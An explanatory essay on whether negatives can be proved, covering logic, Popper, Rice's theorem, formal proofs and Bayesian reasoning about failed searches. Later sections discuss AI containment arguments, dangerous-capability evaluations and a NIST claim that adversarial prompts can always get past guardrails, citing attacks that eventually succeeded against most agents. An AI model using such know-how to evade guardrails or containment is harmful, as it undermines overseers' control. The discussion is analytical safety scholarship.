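# "You cannot prove a negative": when the slogan is wrong, and where absence can be proved

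## What the slogan says and which claims it covers

The common saying "You cannot prove a negative" usually means that nobody can show that something does not exist. On this view, one good sighting could show that there are ghosts, but no search, however long, could show that there are none. Some people go further and treat the saying as a law of logic. Whether it is true depends on where one would have to look for the missing thing and how much certainty one requires for proof.

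The saying turns up most often in arguments about religion and the paranormal. In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales lists God, Bigfoot, unicorns, the Loch Ness Monster and Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among the things that people say cannot be proved not to exist. Hales thinks this belief is wrong. Skeptic, the magazine of the Skeptics Society, later ran the essay in its newsletter, with a remark that skeptics need not concede in debates that a negative can't be proved.

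In arguments over product safety, the negative claim is that a product does no harm. The journalist Tom Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, complains that people keep demanding proof that a technology is harmless. He compares this to proving that there are no black swans, since anyone who has looked and found no harm can only look again in a different way. The US Code of Federal Regulations likewise counts a food additive as safe when competent scientists have a "reasonable certainty" that its intended use is not harmful, because science cannot at present establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty.

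Programmers similarly say that testing can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out for inputs nobody has tried. Developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities before release, and an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, warns that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes most AI researchers, who set out to show what a system can do, from safety researchers, who must give evidence of what nobody, including hostile users, can make it do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, find that current practice provides plenty of evidence of what models can do but little statistically rigorous evidence of what they cannot.

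American judges have used a milder version since at least 1960. In *Elkins v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether federal trials should admit evidence that state police had seized illegally. No statistics showed whether excluding such evidence led to fewer lawless searches, and the Court doubted that anyone could ever assemble them, since "it is never easy to prove a negative". The actual problem was missing records. The Court noted, quoting an earlier dissent, that judges never hear about many of the unlawful searches that turn up nothing.

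Later judges applied the slogan, which concerns non-existence, to negative effects. The political scientist Anthony Fowler describes the mistake in Good Authority's *Chief Justice Roberts and other judges have a hard time with statistics* (2017). In *Arizona Free Enterprise v. Bennett*, opponents of a campaign finance scheme claimed that it reduced private political speech. Political scientists tested the claim and found no evidence for it, but Chief Justice John Roberts dismissed their findings by repeating the slogan. Fowler objects that a negative effect is only a number below zero, and that a good statistical test detects a decrease as readily as an increase. Roberts may have been thinking of speech that never took place and so left no record, but that too is a problem of data.

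### Four kinds of claim

Even among claims about what is or is not there, some are much harder to establish than others. The example of cups in a cupboard shows the difference.

| Kind of claim | Example | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular negative | "This cup is empty." | One look into the cup | One look into the cup |
| Negative existential claim | "No cup in this cupboard has a crack." | Covering every cup | One cup with a crack |
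| Universal claim | "Every cup in this cupboard is free of cracks." | Covering every cup | One cup with a crack |
| Positive existence claim | "Some cup in this cupboard has a crack." | One cup with a crack | Covering every cup |

People who call negatives unprovable mean negative existential claims, which are claims that nothing in some domain has a given property. The domain is the collection the claim covers, here the cups in the cupboard. The slogan is not about particular negatives, which concern a single object, such as the empty cup.

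A universal claim is a claim that everything in a domain has a given property, and every negative existential claim is a universal claim in other words. Write F for any property. Then "nothing is F" and "everything is not F" are equivalent:

¬∃x F(x) ⇔ ∀x ¬F(x)

Here ¬ stands for "not", ∃x for "there is at least one x such that", and ∀x for "for every x". If nothing is F, then any object you pick is not F, since otherwise something would be F. So everything is not F. Conversely, if each object is not F, then nothing is F. "Everything is not F" here means that each single thing is not F, though in English it sometimes means only that not everything is F, as in "all that glitters is not gold". So "no input crashes this program" and "every input is one that does not crash this program" are the same claim, and a proof of one is a proof of the other.

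A "not" at the front of a sentence is therefore a poor guide to how hard the sentence is to prove. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, a section of an online logic textbook, Elaine Rich and Alan Cline take the claim that not all birds can fly and rewrite it:

¬∀x (Bird(x) → CanFly(x))

∃x ¬(Bird(x) → CanFly(x))

∃x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬CanFly(x))

The first step moves the "not" past "every", which turns "every" into "some". The remaining steps, which Rich and Cline spell out, rest on the fact that "if it is a bird, it can fly" is false only for a bird that cannot fly. The last line means "there is a bird that cannot fly", which a baby emu proves.

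The emu is a witness, meaning a single case that proves an existence claim and so refutes the matching negative claim. Someone searching for a witness can stop after finding one. Proving that no witness exists requires an inspection or an argument that covers every member of the domain, because even if forty-nine of fifty cups are good, the last could be cracked.

So the difficulty comes from "every", and claims that sound positive have it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how Popper, a philosopher of science, used both negative and positive-sounding claims to argue against the view that only verifiable statements are scientific. Nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, since a unicorn missing from one place might be in another. Nobody can conclusively verify "all swans are white" either. The same is true of laws of nature. The conservation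 of energy rules out perpetual motion machines everywhere and always, and physicists rely on it without having inspected every machine.

### Closed and open domains

How hard it is to reach every member depends on the domain. A domain is closed if a definition or complete list fixes its members in advance, and open if nobody has a definition or list that they know covers every member.

"There is no milk in this fridge" ranges over a closed domain, so it can be settled by taking everything out and looking at each item. "There is no life elsewhere in the universe" has the same logical form but an open domain. In the University of Texas at Austin textbook, Rich and Cline point out that proving it would require either examining the entire universe with foolproof techniques or reasoning from a model of the universe exact enough to believe. They think it nearly certain that nobody will ever do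 this. Everyday claims can have open domains too. A host can confirm with a few telephone calls that no guest on tonight's list is allergic to nuts, but cannot confirm the same of everyone who will ever eat one of the biscuits.

A closed domain can be very large or even infinite. "No even number above 2 is prime" covers infinitely many numbers, but the definition of "even" determines which numbers they are, and one short argument proves the claim for all of them, since each is divisible by 2. The possible messages to a chatbot that accepts at most 10,000 characters from a fixed alphabet also form a closed domain, because their number is finite, although nobody could try them all. The ways people might use the chatbot's answers form an open domain.

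We can often replace an open claim with a closed one by claiming less. Nobody can inspect every place where a ghost might be, but an hour of footage can settle the claim "No ghost that this camera can record crossed this hallway between midnight and one", at least for someone who trusts the camera. The narrower claim does not rule out a ghost elsewhere, such as in the kitchen.

### Standards of proof

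"Prove" also varies in strength. A deductive proof is an argument whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and mathematicians require this kind of proof. Criminal courts in the United States require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no doubt that a sensible person would take seriously. In most civil cases, a party need only show that its claim is more likely true than not.

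The claim that there is no milk in the fridge can meet any of these standards. A flatmate's remark that the carton ran out at breakfast makes the claim more likely than not. Emptying the fridge shelf by shelf puts it beyond reasonable doubt. It can also be deduced from two premises, that everything in the fridge is on an inventory and that nothing on the inventory is milk. The conclusion follows with certainty, but it is only as reliable as the premises, and someone may have gone shopping since the inventory was made.

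An essay published by Internet Infidels, a secularist organisation, makes a similar point about a negative claim involving a crow, which an observer can check by looking. The result is proof in the sense that scientists, courts and ordinary people use, though not in the mathematician's sense, because the observer may have seen badly, be wrong about what a crow is, or have looked before things changed.

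Some of the disagreement over the saying arises because people change the standard of proof without saying so. Standage's "definitely safe" requires more certainty than observation can provide. Observation cannot provide that certainty for positive claims either, since a swan that looks black may be a white one covered in soot. US food regulators avoid the problem by stating a lower standard and judging additives by it.

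Computer scientists who want to meet the deductive standard for a program or a machine start with a specification, an exact statement of what the system must always or never do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification in every case the model allows. A checking method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false, and complete if it always succeeds in proving the property when the property is true. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, because a checker that always answered "proved" would be complete, and one that never answered "proved" would be sound. For a claim of absence, unsoundness is the worse defect, because an unsound method may certify a program that crashes, whereas an incomplete one leaves some true claims unproved.

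### Who has to prove it

Arguments about the slogan often turn into arguments about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to produce the proof and so loses if neither side can. By custom, the burden lies with whoever makes the claim. Courts and regulators can move it as they see fit, but moving it doesn't change what anyone can prove unless it also brings out new evidence.

In *Rossi v. United States* (1933), the defendants needed a registration and a bond for a still. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to bring positive evidence that these were missing. The circumstances suggested they were, and if they weren't, the defendants could easily have shown this with documents they probably had. The Court put the burden on the defendants for these reasons, not because it considered the negative unprovable.

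Lawyers use the Latin term *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", for a legal requirement that a party prove something it cannot prove. The name recalls the idea that evidence might show that the devil exists but could never show that he doesn't. Yet the claim to be proved can also be positive. In a common example, a firm with a patent on a manufacturing process must show that a rival selling the same article used that process, in a factory the firm cannot enter. One remedy is to give the firm a right to obtain the rival's records. Another is to reverse the burden, so that the court presumes the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise. The rival then has to prove a negative, which it can do by showing how it does make the article.

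The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes both remedies. This law on defective products covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and if it fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer may rebut this presumption, which can mean proving that the product did not have the defect.

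Some people want a similar reversal for AI. *Shifting the burden of proof*, on the blog childrenoficarus, objects to treating a model as safe by default when evaluators find no evidence of danger, and argues that companies should have to prove their models safe. Some developers have already treated doubt as a reason for caution. In 2025, major developers released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to an analysis of the expert-written *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British institute. In the patent case, the reversal works because the rival knows how its own factory runs. An AI company knows more about its model than an outsider does, but it does not know what the model would do for every future user.

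## What logic and mathematics show about proving negatives

### Hales's case against the slogan

Steven Hales gives several arguments in *You Can Prove a Negative*, and some are stronger than others. In the version that Skeptic ran in 2007, Hales starts with the law of non-contradiction, which is that nothing is both true and not true. This law is a negative, and logicians can prove it without any premises. Take any statement P and suppose that P and not-P both hold. That is already a contradiction, so the supposition is false:

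¬(P ∧ ¬P)

Since P can be any statement, this argument covers an unlimited number of cases. That is enough to show that "you cannot prove a negative" is not a law of logic. But it is little help in arguing against someone who believes in ghosts, because the law of non-contradiction holds whether or not ghosts exist.

Hales then points out that any claim can be rewritten as a negative, because the rule of double negation makes P equivalent to not-not-P. A person who can prove that she exists can therefore also prove that she is not non-existent. A defender of the slogan can accept this and still doubt that anyone could prove that nothing in an open domain has a certain property, since double negation provides no such proof. It turns "some cup in this cupboard has a crack" into "it is not the case that no cup in this cupboard has a crack", which one cracked cup still proves, and it turns "there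 are no ghosts" into a longer sentence that is just as hard to prove.

Hales also points out that the slogan is itself a negative, so if anyone could prove it, it would be false. That is correct, but it shows only that nobody can prove the slogan, and a claim can be true without being provable. Similarly, a hermit who says "nobody ever hears me speak" may be right, even though he would be wrong if anyone heard him say it.

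One more step does refute the slogan in its unrestricted form. Let S be the claim that no negative has a proof. Suppose S had a proof. Then S would be true, since only truths have proofs. But S is itself a negative, so a negative would have a proof, and S would be false. This is a contradiction, so S has no proof. But "S has no proof" is also a negative, and this argument has just proved it, so S is false. The defender can avoid this argument by restricting the slogan to claims about what exists in the physical world, since S is not such a claim.

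Hales does have an argument about the physical world, which concerns unicorns:

1. If there had ever been unicorns, the fossil record would contain traces of them.
2. The fossil record contains no such traces.
3. So there have never been any unicorns.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But the second premise is also a negative existential claim. If "the fossil record" means every fossil in the ground, nobody has a list of its contents. If it means only catalogued fossils, the second premise is easy to check, but the first becomes doubtful because a rare animal might have left no fossil that anyone has dug up. Hales expects the complaint that he has not proved his premises, and replies that proving them would take further premises, which would need proof in turn, so anyone who demands proof of every premise will never prove anything, positive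 or negative.

Hales says much the same about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A failed search for Bigfoot does not make its absence certain, since Bigfoot might be in the next stand of trees. But induction does not make positive claims certain either, and people rely on it whenever they expect water to come out of the kitchen tap. Hales concludes that one can prove a negative at least as well as one can prove anything.

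On the website AskPhilosophers, the philosophers Peter Smith and Richard Heck largely agree (Smith and Heck, 2009). Smith recalls that Bertrand Russell once asked the young Ludwig Wittgenstein to admit that there was no rhinoceros in the room. Russell looked under all the desks, but Wittgenstein remained unconvinced, and Smith thinks Wittgenstein was being obtuse. Heck adds that outside mathematics one can rarely "prove" a positive in the strict sense either.

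The rhinoceros is an easy case, though, because a room is a small closed domain and a rhinoceros is hard to overlook. Bigfoot is harder. Hales is right that observation can't give either side certainty, but a Bigfoot in a cage would be as strong as observational evidence gets, and no search of the world's forests would give equally strong evidence that Bigfoot doesn't exist.

### What observation can and cannot settle

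Karl Popper explained this difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, by distinguishing two kinds of universal statement about the world. A strictly universal statement is meant to hold at every place and time. His example is that the energy of a harmonic oscillator, an idealised vibrating system, never falls below a certain amount. A numerically universal statement covers a finite class of things in a particular region of space and time, such as "no human being now living on earth is taller than eight feet". With enough time, someone could replace the statement about height with a long list of statements, each about one person.

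Formal logic does not distinguish strict from numerical universality, since statements of both kinds have the form "for every x". Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, discusses another of Popper's pairs: that every thrown stone follows a parabola, and that every throw measured so far followed a parabola. Physicists can verify the second statement by checking their records, but no number of further measurements will turn it into the first. One sign of the difference is that the second needs words like "so far", which tie it to a particular time.

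Popper held that observation cannot verify strictly universal statements, because nobody can search the whole world to check that it contains nothing a law forbids. The best version of the slogan follows from this reasoning, and it is correct that observation alone cannot verify that something exists nowhere and never will.

Because of the same limit, observation cannot refute a bare existence claim, such as Popper's "there are white ravens". Refuting it would mean proving that no raven is white. Popper therefore classed isolated existence claims as metaphysical, but he thought they could become testable as part of a theory. For example, chemists searched for element 72, now called hafnium, without success until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Similarly, nobody can refute "there are ghosts", but watching a hallway for one night and seeing no ghost would refute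 "a ghost walks down this hallway every night", at least if ghosts are visible.

The discussion so far concerns observation. Popper drew his distinction for statements about the world and mentioned only in passing that it might also apply in mathematics, where "every natural number has a successor" is a statement about an unlimited domain. Mathematicians do not have to check it one number at a time.

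### Proving non-existence in an infinite domain

One negative claim in mathematics is that no fraction (one whole number divided by another) squares to 2. There are infinitely many fractions, and the squares of some come very close to 2. The square of 99/70 is 9801/4900, which is too large by only 1/4900, and the square of 577/408 is too large by only 1/166,464. Someone who tried fractions one after another would keep finding closer ones, but could never tell from the search alone whether a later one would be exact.

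A short proof settles the question:

1. Suppose that some fraction does square to 2. Cancel any common factors, and call the result a/b. Then a and b are not both even, since otherwise one could still cancel a 2.
2. Since (a/b)² = 2, it follows that a² = 2b². So a² is even.
3. The square of an odd number is odd, so a must be even. Write a = 2c, where c is a whole number.
4. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c². So b² is even, and b is even too.
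5. Now a and b are both even, which contradicts step 1. So no fraction squares to 2.

The proof covers every fraction because it uses only what is true of any fraction a/b in lowest terms. It assumes that a witness exists and shows that the witness would need incompatible properties. Mathematicians can do this because the definition of a fraction applies to every fraction, including those nobody has ever written down. "Ghost" has no comparable definition from which to derive a contradiction.

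### Two negatives that computers checked in 2026

Some proofs of non-existence are so long that readers may overlook a mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down around 1637, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. People produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a prize was announced in 1908. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. The correct proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long.

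In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. Its AI model Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Dozens of copies of Claude worked for 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. They produced 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

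A computer check of this kind leaves little room for a hidden gap in the proof, but the formal statement could still differ from the theorem people meant. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that Claude's formal statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

The second example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone by a transformation in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are for whole numbers.

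The classification of finite simple groups lists the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. It also makes the negative claim that no other finite simple groups exist. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) points out that finding many examples does not establish that the search will ever end.

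Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another for nearly a century. A mathematician in 1960 might reasonably have suspected that there were only five, but in 1965 Zvonimir Janko found a sixth, and more soon followed. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

To prove that the list was complete, mathematicians had to work out what any finite simple group must be like, including groups nobody had imagined. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that no finite simple group has an odd number of elements, apart from the cyclic ones. Each of the others therefore contains an involution, a transformation that changes something but undoes itself when repeated. Mathematicians could then identify a group by studying the members that give the same result whether carried out before or after the involution, a strategy Richard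 Brauer had emphasised in 1954.

The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Besides many minor errors, Axiom reports that the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The new proof avoids the problem by taking a different route, according to the project's own page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. Mathematicians had therefore been right about the negative, although part of the published argument for it did not work.

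A separate Lean project, described in Höhn (2026), *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight of the families and fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves that they are simple. Each construction proves that such a group exists, but Höhn states that the project does not include the proof that the list is exhaustive. Constructing every family and all 26 sporadic groups would still not prove that there are no other finite simple groups.

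The proof about fractions and the classification both cover infinite domains, so neither works by checking every member. In some other proofs of non-existence, a computer does check every case, but only after someone has reduced the problem to a finite number of cases.

### The real limit: Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single mechanical procedure can do this for every program and input.

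His result follows from a contradiction. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Then a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to decide whether P would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

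The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If the program does stop, running it long enough will show this, but no amount of waiting will show that it never stops, because it might still stop a moment later. "This program never stops" is a negative existential claim, namely that there is no future step at which the program stops, and running the program is a search for such a step.

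Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns behavioural properties, which depend on what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the word "password". A program's number of lines depends only on its text and is easy to check. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no single procedure can give a correct yes-or-no answer in finite time for every program.

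The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that prints "hello" and then stops will never print "password", and anyone who can read the code can prove it. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes stops without an answer. Such a checker can be sound and succeed on many useful programs, but it cannot be complete for all programs. When the checker finds no proof for a program, a developer can refuse to run it and rewrite it more simply.

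Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a program that one prover cannot judge correctly but another can judge easily. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop, and that always gives an answer, which may be "don't know". The program runs A on the program's own text, then runs forever if A answers "this always stops" and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

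If A never gives a false answer, it cannot answer that this program always stops, because that answer would make the program run forever. A must therefore give some other answer, so the program stops. A person who knows that A never gives false answers can prove in a few lines that the program stops, although A cannot.

From this, Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a safe and trusted system cannot be an artificial general intelligence. They define "safe" as never making a false claim and "trusted" as assumed to be safe, and they require a general intelligence to have some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve. They acknowledge that the result does not apply to looser definitions, which may be enough in practice. Their theorem does not show that a capable system must harm anyone.

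For any fixed set of axioms with no false consequences, there are also programs that never stop, but there is no proof of this from the axioms. Otherwise, one could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs that it never stops. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof would turn up. But engineers rarely write such programs for practical purposes, and they can often add structure that makes a proof easier.

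Turing's and Rice's results also assume programs with unlimited memory. A program with finite memory can be in only finitely many states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. One can therefore decide whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. That could take a very long time, since a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. So engineers look for shortcuts, such as an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

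### Does this mean nobody can prove an AI safe?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines containment as a control strategy that stops the machine from acting when its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to decide whether any given program, on any given input, will cause harm.

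No procedure can decide for every program whether it will cause harm. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This result is about all programs. To apply it to a single machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that it can commit at least one harmful act. They conclude that any practical containment method will have a nonzero error rate, though it may be very small.

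*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the theorem that no procedure can judge every program, but denies that this stops anyone from proving a particular AI system safe. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement either, yet there is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

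Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for some restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, a machine would need powerful sensors and would have to take in the state of the world, which they think rules out the restrictions that verification requires.

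CSER is right about what follows from the theorem. Computability theory does not settle whether a system can stay within what people can verify and still be useful enough, which is an engineering question. The assumption that an AI can run any program is plausible, since AI agents already write and run their own code. But a developer can cut off each of those programs after one minute, which guarantees that it stops.

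The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, which requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A cautious strategy that blocked every program it could not prove harmless would avoid their result, but it would also block many harmless programs. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even if their behaviour is predictable in principle, and it does not suggest that safety proofs will be easy.

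*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a different argument. It claims that a "safety-critical AI system" is a contradiction in terms, because safety-critical engineering depends on enumerating the cases a system will face, and people use AI precisely where nobody can enumerate them. But a proof doesn't always require enumeration. We can prove that no fraction squares to 2 by reasoning from the definition of a fraction. This is harder to do for AI because the situations it meets in the world often form an open domain, with no definition to reason from. *The Alignment Trap* itself lists a way to avoid the problem, which is to limit what AI systems can do so that verification remains feasible.

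### The NIST proof about AI guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are rules and filters meant to block harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is a message written to get past them. According to the announcement, some prompt will always work, and an attacker only has to find it.

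The proof is the work of the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, and it establishes something narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is that some true statements have no proof from a given set of rules. The version comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and concerns the length of computer programs. Let x be a prompt that the guardrails block, let n be a large number, and consider this statement:

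"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

The statement is true of some blocked prompts. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. If prompts can be of any length, the guardrails block infinitely many of them, so infinitely many blocked prompts are not the output of any program of n bits or fewer.

Suppose a reliable checker could confirm a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. Then a programmer could write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof the checker confirms, and then outputs that prompt. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits, so for large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs the prompt, so the statement the checker confirmed is false. A reliable checker can therefore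 never confirm such a statement, even though many of them are true.

This shows that for any checker there are true statements about prompts that it cannot verify. But these statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. They also concern prompts that the guardrails already block. Vassilev concludes from this theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but gives no argument connecting the two.

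The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The theorem applies even to guardrails that block every prompt, since there are infinitely many blocked prompts and some statements about those prompts that no checker can verify. Such a system would be useless, but one that accepted only ten harmless questions from a fixed list would be of some use, and no adversarial prompt would get past its guardrails either. A proof that every useful chatbot is vulnerable would need a further premise about what a useful chatbot has to accept.

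Vassilev also offers a version for real AI systems, which limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can verify the statement. But being unable to prove a false statement is not a limitation. It is also logically possible to list the correct decision for every prompt, because there are finitely many, although Vassilev rightly points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all.

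NIST recommends that developers keep looking for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails when they find them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible even without the theorem, because attackers keep succeeding. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks failed, but repeated attempts succeeded against nearly every AI agent.

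## What a search that finds nothing can show

Most people who say that you cannot prove a negative are thinking of a failed search, such as one for Bigfoot, a software bug or a dangerous ability in an AI model. How much a failed search shows depends largely on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find.

### The probability of absence

Suppose a walker has lost a ring and thinks there is an even chance that it is in a certain field. She searches the field and finds nothing. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the ring is there, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it is there. The search can fail in two ways:

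- The ring is not in the field, which has probability 1 − p.
- The ring is in the field but she misses it, which has probability p(1 − d).

To get the probability that the ring is absent, given that she found nothing, divide the probability of absence by the sum of the two:

P(absent | nothing found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − d))

This reasoning applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It assumes that she would not mistake a bottle cap for the ring.

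If p = 0.5, the ring is in the field in 500 of every 1,000 such searches, on average. If the walker uses a good metal detector and d = 0.9, she misses the ring in 50 of those 500, so she finds nothing in 550 searches. The ring is absent in 500 of those 550, so the probability of absence is 500/550, or about 0.91. If she only glances over the grass and d = 0.1, she misses the ring 450 times and finds nothing in 950 searches. The probability of absence is then 500/950, or about 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 she started with.

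The starting probability matters too. If she was 99% sure that she dropped the ring in the field, there is only about a 9% chance that it is absent, even after she searches with the metal detector. If she thought there was only a 1% chance that it was there, she is about 99% sure that it is absent after a glance, but she was 99% sure before she looked. People can be very confident that something is absent after a search that added almost nothing to their confidence.

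Repeating a poor search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If each search has a chance d of finding a ring that is there, the chance that k independent searches all miss it is (1 − d)^k, so 22 glances with d = 0.1 are about as good as one search with d = 0.9. But if the ring lies under a leaf, every glance will miss it for the same reason, so the later glances add nothing to the first.

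### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A related saying is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is false for any search that had some chance of success (d above 0), because finding nothing makes absence more probable unless the searcher was already certain.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made this argument in 2009, using the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of evidence. For a failed search, this ratio is the probability of finding nothing if the thing is absent, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it is present. It equals 1/(1 − d), where d is the probability that the search finds the thing if it is present. The ratio is 10 when d = 0.9 and about 1.1 when d = 0.1. Sober thinks the saying survives because it seems harmless to say that something makes no difference when it makes only a small one.

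The geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the saying in 1895, did not always follow it. Two years later Bell argued that the sea had not covered the land where glaciers left foreign boulders, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few. If Bell was right about the traces, d was high. It was much lower for the coelacanth. Palaeontologists knew of no fossils of this fish from after the Cretaceous period and believed it had died out then, but in 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. The same doubt applies to Hales's argument about unicorns.

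Sometimes d is so close to 1 that nobody would bother with the formula, as when Russell searched a room for a rhinoceros. According to MacDonald (1993), in *Russell, Wittgenstein and the problem of the rhinoceros*, he looked under the desks half-jokingly. In a letter to Lady Ottoline Morrell, dated 1 November 1911 in BRACERS (2003), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence at McMaster University, he complained that Wittgenstein "wouldn't admit that it was certain" that there was no rhinoceros in the room. In his letter to her the next day, transcribed at BRACERS, he called Wittgenstein a fool who "thinks nothing empirical is knowable".

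Suppose the chance of a rhinoceros in the room was one in a million before Russell looked, and his chance of overlooking one was also one in a million. After he looked and saw none, the chance that one was there would be about one in a trillion. That is still not zero, so if "certain" means a probability of exactly 1, Wittgenstein was right.

### How sampling turns into proof

Russell could only guess his chance of overlooking a rhinoceros. Vets who want to show that a herd is free of a disease can calculate their chance of missing it, because they choose how many animals to test and know roughly how often the test misses an infected one.

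The US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, APHIS, publishes a formula for the number of animals to test in APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*. With its symbols renamed, it is:

n = [1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)] × [N − (sD − 1)/2] / s

N is the number of animals in the herd, D is the smallest number of infected animals the vets want to be able to detect, and s is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects an infected animal. The confidence level c is the chance that the survey finds at least one infected animal if the herd has D. For a herd of 1,000 with at least 10 infected animals, a perfect test and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 258.

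If ten of 1,000 animals are infected and vets test 258 at random, 742 animals go untested. The chance that one infected animal is among the untested is 742/1,000. If it is, the chance that a second is too is 741/999, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.05, the chance that the vets miss all ten infected animals.

The 95% is therefore d, the chance of finding the disease if it is there, and people easily confuse it with the probability that the herd is healthy. If the vets thought beforehand that the disease was as likely to be present as not, then after a clean survey the herd is about 95% likely to be healthy. But if an outbreak next door had led them to put the chance of disease at 90%, the herd is only about 69% likely to be healthy after the same survey.

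Testing more animals quickly reduces the chance of a miss:

| Animals tested, out of 1,000 | Chance of missing all 10 infected animals |
|---|---|
| 258 | About 5% |
| 500 | About 0.09% |
| 900 | About 1 in 15 billion |
| 991 | 0 |

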